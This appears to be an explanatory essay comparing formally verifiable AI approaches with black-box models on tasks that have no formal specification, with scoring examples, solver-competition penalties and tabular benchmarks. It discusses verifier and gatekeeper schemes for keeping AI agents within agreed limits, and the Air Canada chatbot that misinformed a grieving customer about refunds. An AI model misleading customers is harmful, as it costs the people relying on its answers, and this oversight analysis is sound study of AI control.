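# Comparing AI approaches on tasks that have no formal specification

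## What a formal specification is, and why its absence leaves a blank in the comparison

Most of the capable AI systems in use today are large neural networks. Engineers train them on enormous amounts of data to produce a file of numbers, but nobody can tell what the system will do by reading those numbers. Researchers call such a system a black-box model because people know its behaviour mainly from testing. An analyzable approach builds AI whose behaviour people can prove mathematically or follow step by step. Examples include hand-written rules, verified controllers (control programs that come with a proof), and learned models kept simple enough to read.

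A developer or country that used only analyzable approaches would suffer a competitive loss. One way to estimate it is to run analyzable and other systems on the same tasks and compare their scores. The difference is called the capability gap. This works for some tasks, but for open-ended ones, such as conversation or essay writing, there is usually no score for the analyzable approach. A proof requires a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must do, and nobody has written an adequate one for these tasks.

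People disagree about how to count the empty entries. Some treat the gap as total, and others leave the tasks out. Two other options are to measure how much economic value is out of reach and to have human judges score every system. It is hard to choose among these without knowing what is missing, which is easiest to see by looking at a task that has a formal specification.

### A specification for a heated room

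A formal specification states, in mathematics or logic, what counts as acceptable behaviour, precisely enough for a machine to check. The classroom example is a thermostat. *HyLTL* (Bresolin, 2013), a paper on a logic for machines that mix on-off switching with continuous change, gives a complete specification of one.

Let x be the room temperature in degrees. With the heater off, the room cools at a rate of 0.2x per unit of time. With the heater on, it warms at a rate of 30 − 0.2x. These two equations are the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The controller has two rules. When the heater is off, it may come on once the temperature drops below 19, and it must come on by 17. When the heater is on, it may go off once the temperature passes 21, and it must go off by 23. The specification takes one line:

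G (x ≥ 15 ∧ x ≤ 25)

G means "always" and ∧ means "and", so the line requires the temperature to stay between 15 and 25 degrees at every moment.

A verifier is a procedure that checks a system or its output against a specification, relative to a world model. A person can check this thermostat by hand. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The temperature falls until the heater comes on, which must happen by 17 degrees, and then rises until the heater goes off, which must happen by 23. So the room always stays between 17 and 23 degrees, which is inside the limits. This argument covers infinitely many possible histories of the room, which no amount of testing could do.

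Software checks the specification indirectly. It takes the opposite of the specification ("at some moment the temperature is below 15 or above 25") and builds a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the histories in which this happens. It then combines this machine with the model of the thermostat and searches for a history that both allow. If none exists, the specification holds; otherwise, the software returns the history as a counterexample. For example, if the first rule were loosened so that the heater could stay off down to 14 degrees, the counterexample would be a room that cools to 14.5 while the heater stays off. The follow-up paper *Improving HyLTL model checking of hybrid systems* (2013) used a program called PhaVer to confirm two further properties of the same thermostat, that the heater never comes on above 21 degrees and that it always comes on eventually after the room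 falls below 18.

A room that starts at 30 degrees breaks the thermostat's specification before the controller has done anything. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software so that people can certify it, works through a similar thermostat and lists what the guarantee depends on, including the starting temperature, the thermometer's error, how fast the room can warm or cool, and the delay before the heater responds. If the thermometer takes ten readings a second, the controller runs twice a second and messages between them take a tenth of a second, the delay is about 0.7 seconds. The switching points therefore have to be far enough inside the limits to allow for the thermometer's error and any temperature change during the delay. The report concludes that writing requirements even for a system this simple "can be quite subtle". Yet a thermostat is much easier to specify than most jobs,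 because the only thing anyone cares about is one number on a thermometer.

### A specification for a good reply

The task "reply well to a grieving customer" came up in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights after a grandmother's death. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that the chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not allow. The British Columbia tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

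What formal specification would have ruled that reply out and let good replies through?

A checklist could require the reply to contain a phrase of sympathy from an approved list and a link to the bereavement policy, and a program could check both instantly. But the misleading reply would have met the link requirement, since it linked to the correct information. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that Air Canada pointed to that link in its own defence. A reply containing only "Sorry for your loss" and a web address would also pass.

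We could require accuracy, meaning that every statement about fares must agree with the airline's policy. The policy can be written in logic, since it amounts to a condition that the application comes before the trip. The reply is harder to formalize because it is in English. A checker would have to turn "you can sort that out when you get back" into a logical claim about refunds, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what an English sentence conveys to a reader. A neural network could do the translation, but then any proof would apply only to the network's translation. Accuracy also isn't enough, because "No refunds after travel" is accurate but a bad reply to someone trying to get to a funeral.

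A specification that directly forbids replies that harm the customer would be hard to formalise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why for nearly the same rule, that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about edge cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way of extracting beliefs from the system, which is difficult for a black-box model.

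A last resort is a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with a good reply. Customers could rate the conversation out of five, and the specification could require at least a four. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies stop tracking what they stand for once a system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. As the Air Canada case suggests, a grieving customer who has just read that a refund is available might well give the conversation a five and discover the error only weeks later.

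Specialists in formal verification were pessimistic about specifying such tasks well before modern chatbots. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) thought it might be impossible to write a formal specification for any task that involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. *VERIFAI* (2019), a paper on a toolkit for analysing AI systems, lists conversing in natural language as a similar case.

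For some systems, Seshia and colleagues also get around the problem by specifying the whole machine instead of the difficult component. Seshia (2021) points out in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* that nobody can define "a car" in logic, so nobody can fully specify the neural network that recognises cars for an automatic brake. But the braking vehicle as a whole has a simple specification that doesn't refer to the network: its distance from every object must always exceed some minimum.

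This trick works poorly for the grieving customer, because the vehicle's success can be measured as a physical distance, while the chatbot's success depends on what it says. An airline could still write a specification for the systems around the chatbot, such as a rule that its payment system never issues a refund the policy forbids. But Air Canada refused the refund, so that rule would have been satisfied even though the customer was misinformed.

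### What must not happen, and what counts as doing well

The refund rule is a safety specification, a formal specification of what must not happen. A task specification is a formal specification of what counts as doing the task well. A system can easily satisfy a safety specification while doing its task badly. A broken heater in a cool room satisfies "The temperature never exceeds 25", and a chatbot that never replies satisfies a rule against harmful advice. For the thermostat, one formula serves as both specifications, because staying within the limits is most of what anyone asks of a heating system. For most work, a safety specification is easier to write than a task specification, but it doesn't provide a score for quality.

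Safety specifications are central to guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, all of which the thermostat has in simple form. Together they produce a quantitative guarantee about the system. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification, and a weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

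The strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe in the model for n steps. Then the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

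Each part comes in grades. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). Level 1 is a pool of human judges, level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box model interprets, and level 3 is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties. A policy like "be kind and accurate", with a language model judging compliance, is therefore on the scale, but near the bottom, where it gives no strong guarantee. Some advocates of the approach concede that chatbots are a poor fit for it.

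### Which systems need a specification in order to run

Most kinds of analyzable system can still act without a specification, and a heating experiment shows why. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) simulated a five-zone building through one January in Pittsburgh and in Tucson and compared several controllers. One was the building's default set of hand-written rules. Another kind was black-box, combining a learned model of how the building heats and cools with an optimiser that tries random sequences of settings and picks the one that looks best. An earlier controller of this kind was so erratic that, under identical weather, it had more than a 10% chance of choosing the highest setting in its range and more than a 10% chance of choosing the lowest.

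An and colleagues built a controller by running the black-box method many times on each of a set of situations, keeping its most frequent choice, and fitting a decision tree to the results. A decision tree is a chain of simple comparisons (is the room below 19 degrees? is anyone in it?) that ends in a setting, so a person can trace any decision. Compared with the hand-written rules, the best black-box controller saved 129.6 kilowatt-hours a month in Pittsburgh and 32.5 in Tucson. The tree saved more in both cities, 149.6 in Pittsburgh and 71.8 in Tucson.

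The tree can run without a safety specification, but An and colleagues wrote one so they could prove things about the tree. It requires the tree to choose a target above the current temperature when the room is too cold, and below it when the room is too warm. Their program checked every endpoint of each tree, 599 for Pittsburgh and 1,646 for Tucson, and corrected 88 in the Tucson tree that broke the rule for cold rooms. For rooms already in the comfortable range, they had no proof, only an estimated probability of about 95% that the room stays comfortable. The tree did depend on a task specification, because it copies an optimiser that maximised a formula trading energy use against discomfort. But a tree could equally copy a human caretaker's choices, which would require no formula.

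The range of approaches looks like this:

| Approach | What determines its behaviour | Does it need a formal specification to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | A programmer's instructions | No |
| Interpretable learned model | Data, stored in a form people can read | No |
| Verified controller | Rules or a readable model | Only for the proof |
| Controller that software generates from a specification | The specification | Yes |
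| Guaranteed safe AI | Any AI system, with a verifier checking it or its outputs | Yes, if only verified outputs may go out |

Guaranteed safe AI, in the bottom row, can contain a black-box model as well as replace one. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system at the core was produced, and it can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification. In either case, there is no guarantee for a task that has no specification.

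### Why a black-box model can attempt the task anyway

Language models can write a good reply to a bereaved customer, though nobody gave them a definition of one, because their training doesn't require a definition. A model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of human writing, including many letters of condolence and customer-service emails. People then compare pairs of its replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to give each reply a score r that fits these choices. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies with high scores.

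Although this method uses plenty of exact mathematics, its scoring model is a poor specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most data of this kind cannot determine a unique scoring rule, even in unlimited quantities, and that the learned scorer is typically as hard to interpret as the model it trains. The scorer captures what raters tended to prefer, which overlaps with what makes a reply good but does not define it.

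In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used this difference to explain which kinds of work machines take over. Conventional software, which he calls Software 1.0, "easily automates what you can specify". In the 1980s that meant jobs like typing and bookkeeping, where a programmer could write down the procedure. Neural networks, which he calls Software 2.0, easily automate what people can verify. The system must be able to practise the task, which means starting afresh each time, making many attempts efficiently, and getting an automatic reward for each. Mathematics and programming fit well. For tasks that don't fit, Karpathy thinks progress is slower because it has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over from other training. He includes creative and strategic work among these tasks.

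Training on automatic rewards was routine by then. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes it as the major new stage developers added to language model training in 2025.

Karpathy uses "specify" and "verify" differently from formal methods researchers. He uses "specify" to mean writing down how to do a job, whereas a formal specification describes an acceptable result and leaves the method open. He uses "verify" to mean checking one attempt, but Bresolin's verifier covers every possible history of the room at once. A program that passes a thousand tests is verified in Karpathy's sense, but it might still fail on the next input.

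Replying to a grieving customer falls outside both of Karpathy's categories, because no programmer can write the procedure and no automatic check can grade the result. The comparison is asymmetric because black-box models still do this task every day, having learned from imitation and human preferences to produce a usable reply.

### Three meanings of "cannot be scored"

People who compare the two kinds of system often say that the analyzable one "cannot be scored" on open-ended tasks. This can mean any of three things, each with different consequences.

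A blank in the comparison can mean that there is no output to score because the system cannot attempt the task. A thermostat, for example, cannot reply to a grieving customer. Neither can a guaranteed safe system that may release only verified outputs, if there is no specification to verify them against.

A blank can mean that the system attempts the task but nobody can prove anything about the result. A chatbot made of hand-written rules, like Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA in the 1960s, will answer the customer, probably with a stock phrase. It has no guarantee, but neither does a black-box model. The comparison should therefore leave the blank in a column for proofs and still give the rule-based chatbot a number for performance, even if it is a low one.

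The absence of a formal specification can also mean that no program can mark the output, though a person can still read and grade both systems' replies. This limit comes from the task, so it applies to every system. If it were the reason for leaving the analyzable entry blank, the black-box entry would have to be blank too.

A proof, an automatic score and an attempt at the task can be missing in any combination. Before An and colleagues checked their decision tree, it could do its task and a simulator could score it automatically, but nobody had proved anything about it. A condolence letter from ELIZA has neither a proof nor an automatic score, but the letter exists, and only a missing attempt leaves a real gap in a table of scores.

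### Ten tasks

The comparison can depend heavily on how we treat the missing scores. In a made-up example, there are ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The analyzable system can attempt three of them, and the black-box model attempts all ten.

| Task | Analyzable system | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 |
| 2 | 85 | 88 |
| 3 | 80 | 84 |
| 4 to 10, each | blank | 70 |

With the blanks excluded, the analyzable system averages 85 on the three shared tasks and the black-box model averages 88, a capability gap of 3 points.

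If each blank counts as zero, the analyzable system's total is still 255, but it is spread over ten tasks, for an average of 25.5. The black-box model has 264 points from the first three tasks and 490 from the other seven, for an average of 75.4. Scoring the blanks this way changes the gap to 49.9 points, even though both systems are the same as before.

The blank is a bigger problem for ratios. The black-box score is about 1.02 times the analyzable one on task 1 and 1.05 times on task 3. On task 4 the black-box score is 70 and the analyzable one is blank, so the ratio is undefined. If the blank is replaced with a zero, people usually call the ratio infinite, which makes the average over all ten tasks infinite regardless of the other nine results.

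The seven scores of 70 also depend on somebody having marked the open-ended work, presumably by having people read it. The lack of an automatic mark therefore cannot be why the analyzable system's entries are empty.

Another measure is coverage, the share of the work that the analyzable system can attempt, regardless of how well it scores. It can attempt three of the ten tasks, so its coverage by number is 30%. If those three tasks account for only a tenth of the economic value of all ten, its coverage by value is 10%.

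## The view that the gap is total

People who call the capability gap total roughly mean that an approach that cannot attempt tasks requiring language and judgment is no substitute for one that can, however well it does everything else. For example, an airline that used only formally verified software might have a payment system that follows the refund policy without exception, but none of its software could answer a grieving customer. Making the payment system faster, or proving more about it, wouldn't help that customer.

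### Why explicit software might not replace general AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds comes close to this position in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that looks for bugs by running programs on randomised inputs, and he wants verification to be part of a portfolio of safety work. But he objects to the idea that AI should write formally verified tools for people to use instead of generally capable AI. He calls this "uncompetitive", because he doesn't think explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Where explicit software does perform better, he is happy to use it. Elsewhere he expects a "residual" whose risks somebody still has to deal with.

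He also doubts that people would stick to tools. Anyone could turn a powerful tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

Other critics of formal verification note that a proof needs a complete set of rules to deduce from. We have such rules for chess and programming languages, but not for biology or conversation. To prove that a chatbot's answer will never misinform anyone, someone would have to build a world model that includes the minds of everyone the answer reaches. The builder can't tell who those people are, because the person who gets the answer might post it online or email it to a stranger. Hatfield-Dodds raises a related objection to guaranteed safe AI, that its proofs hold only relative to a world model, so somebody still has to show that the model matches the world.

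ELIZA showed that a system can still attempt a reply when rules are missing, though without any guarantee. A narrow enough specification can also avoid the difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines, which he reads as requiring a proof that each piece of DNA is safe for humans. He says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposal answer that the machine would only compare each order with a list of approved sequences, which is easy to formalise. But a machine that checks a list doesn't design new drugs, so the narrow specification doesn't reduce the residual.

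### The top of the alignment tax

None of these critics calls the gap infinite. The closest published idea is the upper extreme of the "alignment tax", which is the extra time, compute or lost performance involved in building an AI system that does what people want instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, calls this extreme "Max Tax" and describes it as the case where aligning the system loses all of its performance, which makes alignment "functionally impossible". AISafety.info's *what is an alignment tax* describes the extreme more broadly, as an aligned system that might take forever to develop, need infinite compute, or be completely useless. Both pages treat this extreme as an edge case and expect the real tax to be lower. Neither is about analyzable approaches in particular.

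In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. By this measure, a thermostat's tax on condolence letters has no finite value, since no amount of computation will get a thermostat to write one. Leike doesn't draw that conclusion, but his measure does separate an ability that takes more computation from one that is missing. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable when AI systems do alignment research, but that can only apply to abilities that more computation can recover.

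### Can anyone write the missing specification?

The gap would be permanent if the missing specifications were impossible to write. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this is so for harm. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is to someone who hasn't seen the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is:

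I(O; I) < H(O)

Young argues that every specification leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. The proof sketch assumes that the truth about harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine that truth completely, so Young concludes that none can exist.

This argument does not depend on harm. What makes an essay good is also external to any formula, so the same reasoning would rule out a complete task specification for essay writing. But it would also rule out the specification for the heated room. Whether the room is between 15 and 25 degrees is a fact about the room, external to any formula, yet the one-line formula captures it exactly. So a truth can be external to a specification without containing anything the specification lacks. Young's proof assumes that it cannot, which is the step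 the proof most needs to establish.

Young's point about disagreement is more convincing. The paper defines "semantic entropy" as the spread of meanings that people attach to a word, which is zero when everyone means the same thing. Suppose 70 people out of 100 call a hospital's triage decision harmful and 30 do not. A specification that gives one verdict can agree with at most 70 of them. This limit also applies to task quality, because readers disagree about essays too. But any single verdict has this limit, whether it comes from a specification, a black-box model or a doctor.

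Even if we accept the theorem, it shows only that specifications are incomplete, not that they capture nothing. Young proposes grading them by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O). In Young's example, the true labels for 1,000 triage cases carry 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, or half of the information. Young concedes that the framework offers little guidance on measuring these quantities for real concepts.

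### A gap on tasks that do have a specification

A perfect specification might not close the gap either. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about systems that can answer a question or say "don't know". It uses these definitions:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people **trusts** a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
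- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that is accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning. Their proof covers program verification (here, deciding whether a program stops on every input), planning, and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

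The proof for program verification uses the system to build a program, G, which takes two inputs, another program P and a record of the system's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "P always stops", G runs P on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise, G stops immediately. If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly judged to stop. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore prove that G always stops.

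The system itself can never reach that verdict. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of the verdict. G would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

"Always stops" is an exact specification, as are the goals of the planning and network tasks, so the theorem shows a gap on tasks that people can specify. The gap is odd, though, because the unsolvable problem is custom-built for one system, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining the system to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the retrained system has a G of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result, under some conditions on the system doing the checking, to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, which is close to a verifier's job.

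The theorem doesn't change the comparison between analyzable and black-box systems. It covers any system that runs as a program, including a language model. A black-box model that sometimes gives wrong answers is an exception, but this doesn't help it with G. If the model declared that its own G always stops, G would run forever when given the record of that declaration, so the declaration would be false.

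### What "infinite" means as a score

Of the three arguments so far, one is that analyzable software can't replace general AI. The other two are impossibility arguments, and they don't show that the gap is total. An infinite gap results from the choice of scoring rule.

One such rule is a ratio with a zero in the denominator. In the ten-task example, the black-box model scored 70 on each of the seven tasks that the analyzable system left blank. If we give the analyzable system a token 1 point for each blank instead of a zero, the black-box model's score is on average about 49 times the analyzable system's. With 0.1 points it is about 490 times, and with 0.01 points about 4,900 times. All three token scores mean "practically useless", yet the choice among them determines almost the whole result. If we put the zeros back and divide the analyzable system's score by the black-box model's instead,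 the infinity disappears, and the analyzable system achieves 29% of the black-box model's score on average.

The other rule lets the worst task decide. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places this rule at one end of a family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent p is:

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, in which strong scores make up for weak ones. As p falls, strong scores make up for less, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score counts. In the ten-task example, the result is then 0 for the analyzable system and 70 for the black-box model.

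Fourati applied several of these averages to published scores, across ten mental abilities, for the language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, which makes its overall score zero under the strict rules. Fourati does think that a system with no long-term memory cannot count as general, whatever its average, and holders of the total view say much the same about language. But he considers the strict rules too punitive and prefers to average over the whole range of p from −1 to 1. A rule that gives an analyzable system zero because of its blanks would also have given GPT-5 zero, the same score as a thermostat.

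### How solver competitions score a failure

Solvers are programs that search for solutions to logical and mathematical puzzles. They often fail to finish, so organizers of solver competitions have had to decide how to score a missing answer.

Average running time doesn't work for comparing solvers, as *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) illustrates with two solvers and 100 problems. Solver A finishes 99 of them in a second each and never finishes the last. Solver B never finishes any. Both have an infinite average running time, but hardly anyone would consider them equally good. Graham and colleagues point out that users eventually stop waiting for a program that doesn't finish. A delivery company, for example, eventually sends its drivers out with whatever routes it has. A failure is therefore no worse than having to use the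 backup plan. They prove that if someone's preferences between solvers meet six conditions, those preferences can be represented by a score that runs from 0 for a run that hits the time limit to 1 for an instant solution.

Competitions usually do something cruder and charge a fixed penalty. With a time limit T and a penalty factor k, the penalised average runtime is:

PAR-k = (total time on solved problems + k × T × number of unsolved problems) / number of problems

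SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets a limit of 5,000 seconds for its main track in 2026 and uses k = 2, so each unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds. (It adds up the times instead of averaging them, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for puzzles built from weighted yes-or-no choices, switched its main rankings this year from the number of problems solved to PAR-2. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) reports that other researchers use k = 10 and that several competitions only count solved problems.

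DivingFalconSolver, an extreme specialist in this year's Pseudo-Boolean Competition, handles only one type of puzzle, the market split problem. It attempted nine of the 585 problems in its track and solved five. The organisers counted each problem it skipped as unsolved, at 7,200 seconds, which brought its total to 4,179,606 seconds. The winner, Local-PB, solved 369 problems and had a total of 1,607,474 seconds. DivingFalconSolver rightly came last, but its total was 2.6 times the winner's, so the gap was finite.

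The penalty determines how much speed counts relative to the number of problems solved. In another track of the same competition, the third-place solver solved 393 problems and the fifth-place solver solved 397. The third-place solver ranked higher because it was faster, spending about 33,000 seconds on the problems it solved, compared with about 71,000 for the other. Four extra solutions don't make up for that difference at k = 2, but they do at k = 3, where the two solvers would swap places. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, describe the size of the penalty as "a subjective choice", and Graham and colleagues call the factor arbitrary.

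Sometimes the choice of penalty, k, hardly matters. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds. TCT failed on 65 problems and TOT failed on 151. TOT's score is 2.0 times TCT's at k = 1, 2.2 times at k = 2 and 2.3 times at k = 10. Raising k further would bring the ratio towards 151/65, or about 2.32, and no higher. The ratio grows without limit only when one system never fails, as the black-box model is assumed never to do in the ten-task example.

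Dolan and Moré found a way to avoid choosing a penalty for failures. For each problem, they divide a solver's time by the best time any solver achieved. They plot the share of problems on which the solver comes within a factor τ of the best, for every τ. A failure gets a ratio at least as large as any other, and its exact value doesn't affect the comparison. Each solver's curve levels off at the share of problems that the solver can solve. On one set of problems, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61%, while SNOPT was fastest less often but eventually solved over 90%.

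The same plot works for the ten tasks if we divide the best score by each system's score. The analyzable system's curve reaches 30% by τ = 1.05, because the system is within 5% of the best score on three tasks, and stays there however large τ becomes. The black-box model's curve is at 100% throughout. The plot shows the small capability gap on shared tasks separately from the large gap in coverage, without assigning a value to missing scores.

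The one nearly infinite penalty in solver competitions is for wrong answers. In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a single wrong answer removes a solver from the ranking for that category of problems, although its developers may submit up to three fixes. A solver that declines to answer receives only the fixed penalty. Under the same rule, a customer service chatbot that invented a refund policy would be removed from the ranking, while a verified system that gave no answer would stay in it. That would be a strange way to judge customer service, but treating silence as infinitely bad is at least as strange.

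### Replacing general AI and ranking tools

The infinite gap is a poor way to rank systems. By this measure, a pocket calculator is infinitely worse than a person, because a person can both multiply and write a letter. A thermostat is also infinitely worse. An analyzable system that covered nine of the ten tasks would have the same infinite gap as one that covered three, so years of progress would not change the number.

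People who hold the total view can reply that their claim is about whether one system can replace another, not about how the tools rank. Hatfield-Dodds limits his objection to people who want verified software "instead of having generally capable AI". Replacement is pass-or-fail, so a system that can't hold a conversation doesn't replace one that people use mainly for conversation, however well it does other things.

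This reply seems right, but it makes "total" mean "fails the requirement", which is not a number that anyone can average with other results or use to estimate a competitive loss. Whether the software fails also depends on who sets the requirement. An airline that needs one system to do everything cannot use the verified software as a replacement, but an airline willing to keep some staff to answer bereaved customers can, at the finite cost of their wages.

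## The view that unspecifiable tasks should be left out

Some advocates of analyzable approaches would leave tasks that can't be formally specified out of the comparison. They would compare a verified grid controller only with other grid controllers, not on whether it can write a condolence letter. An airline makes a similar choice when it keeps staff to answer bereaved customers so that its software doesn't have to handle conversation.

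Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues named guaranteed safe AI, doesn't think the approach is promising for building safe chatbots. Natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable to her. She thinks the approach suits scientifically well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as managing electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes.

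This doesn't rule out everything that involves people. Ammann worries about problems that depend on what individuals do when their behavior doesn't average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, the expected number of kettles is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, so a grid operator can predict the total to within a few percent without knowing anything about any one household. Prediction is harder at half-time in a cup final, because the households stop acting independently. A chatbot answers one customer at a time, so the differences between customers don't average out.

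Ammann also responds to the objection that this leaves too little. Each application would be narrow, but the method for producing them would be general, so many applications together could cover a wide range of tasks. Whether they do depends on how much work each one takes, since a grid and a supply chain each need their own world model and specification.

### ARIA's criteria for a suitable application

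The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme on this idea, though it later changed the programme's direction. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. A "gatekeeper" would check that an AI agent stays within agreed limits, allowing commercial uses where reliability matters, "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales".

Ammann excludes chatbots because nobody can specify what they should do, while the thesis excludes sales because reliability matters less there. These two reasons don't always apply to the same task. The job of Air Canada's chatbot was hard to specify, but reliability still mattered.

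The thesis lists seven criteria for applications that could make a good early demonstration:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current methods.
- It is "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail.
- It is "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the result.
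- It needs high trust, and unreliability is currently holding back the use of AI.
- The data and models are free of systemic bias, or there is a plan for dealing with it.
- Mastering the problem at large scale could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- People already have some way of predicting or controlling the system, which gives the new method something to beat.

Dalrymple's candidates include power grids, phone networks, clinical trials and aircraft, as well as less obvious ones such as robots in human environments and "complex business processes".

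These criteria are sensible for a funder choosing a first demonstration, but they would be a poor way to choose tasks for comparing analyzable and black-box systems. The "known" and "predictable" criteria select tasks for which someone can build a world model, and the trust criterion selects tasks where black-box models are having trouble. An analyzable system should do well on such tasks even if it is useless for most others. The last criterion is a partial safeguard, because the new system can still lose to the existing one.

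### Interpretable models on structured data

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a different boundary, around structured data with meaningful features, which is roughly a spreadsheet whose columns stand for something, like age or number of previous arrests. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability. On well-prepared data of this kind, she argues, there is often no significant difference in performance between deep neural networks and much simpler models.

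Some of her evidence comes from a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and assumptions behind them, and trying again. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use only a few features.

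Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. An algorithm called CORELS found the short model by minimising

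(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

COMPAS is a weak baseline, though. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. So the example shows that a secret formula can be needlessly complicated, but we can't infer from it how three rules would compare with a good neural network.

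A benchmark called *TabArena* (2025) gives a more direct test. It ranks methods by their predictions on 51 spreadsheet-like datasets. The main interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which belongs to a family called additive models. In its basic form, the prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each column:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. The EBM is a reasonable choice to represent interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen such methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs among the best at predicting numerical values.

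*TabArena* uses Elo ratings, as in chess. The expected chance that method A beats method B on a dataset is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)). *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a newer model, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026:

| Method | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,292 | 1,254 |
| LightGBM (a black box made of many decision trees) | 1,532 | 1,410 |
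| A leading neural network | 1,569 (RealMLP) | 1,957 (Kumo-Tabular) |

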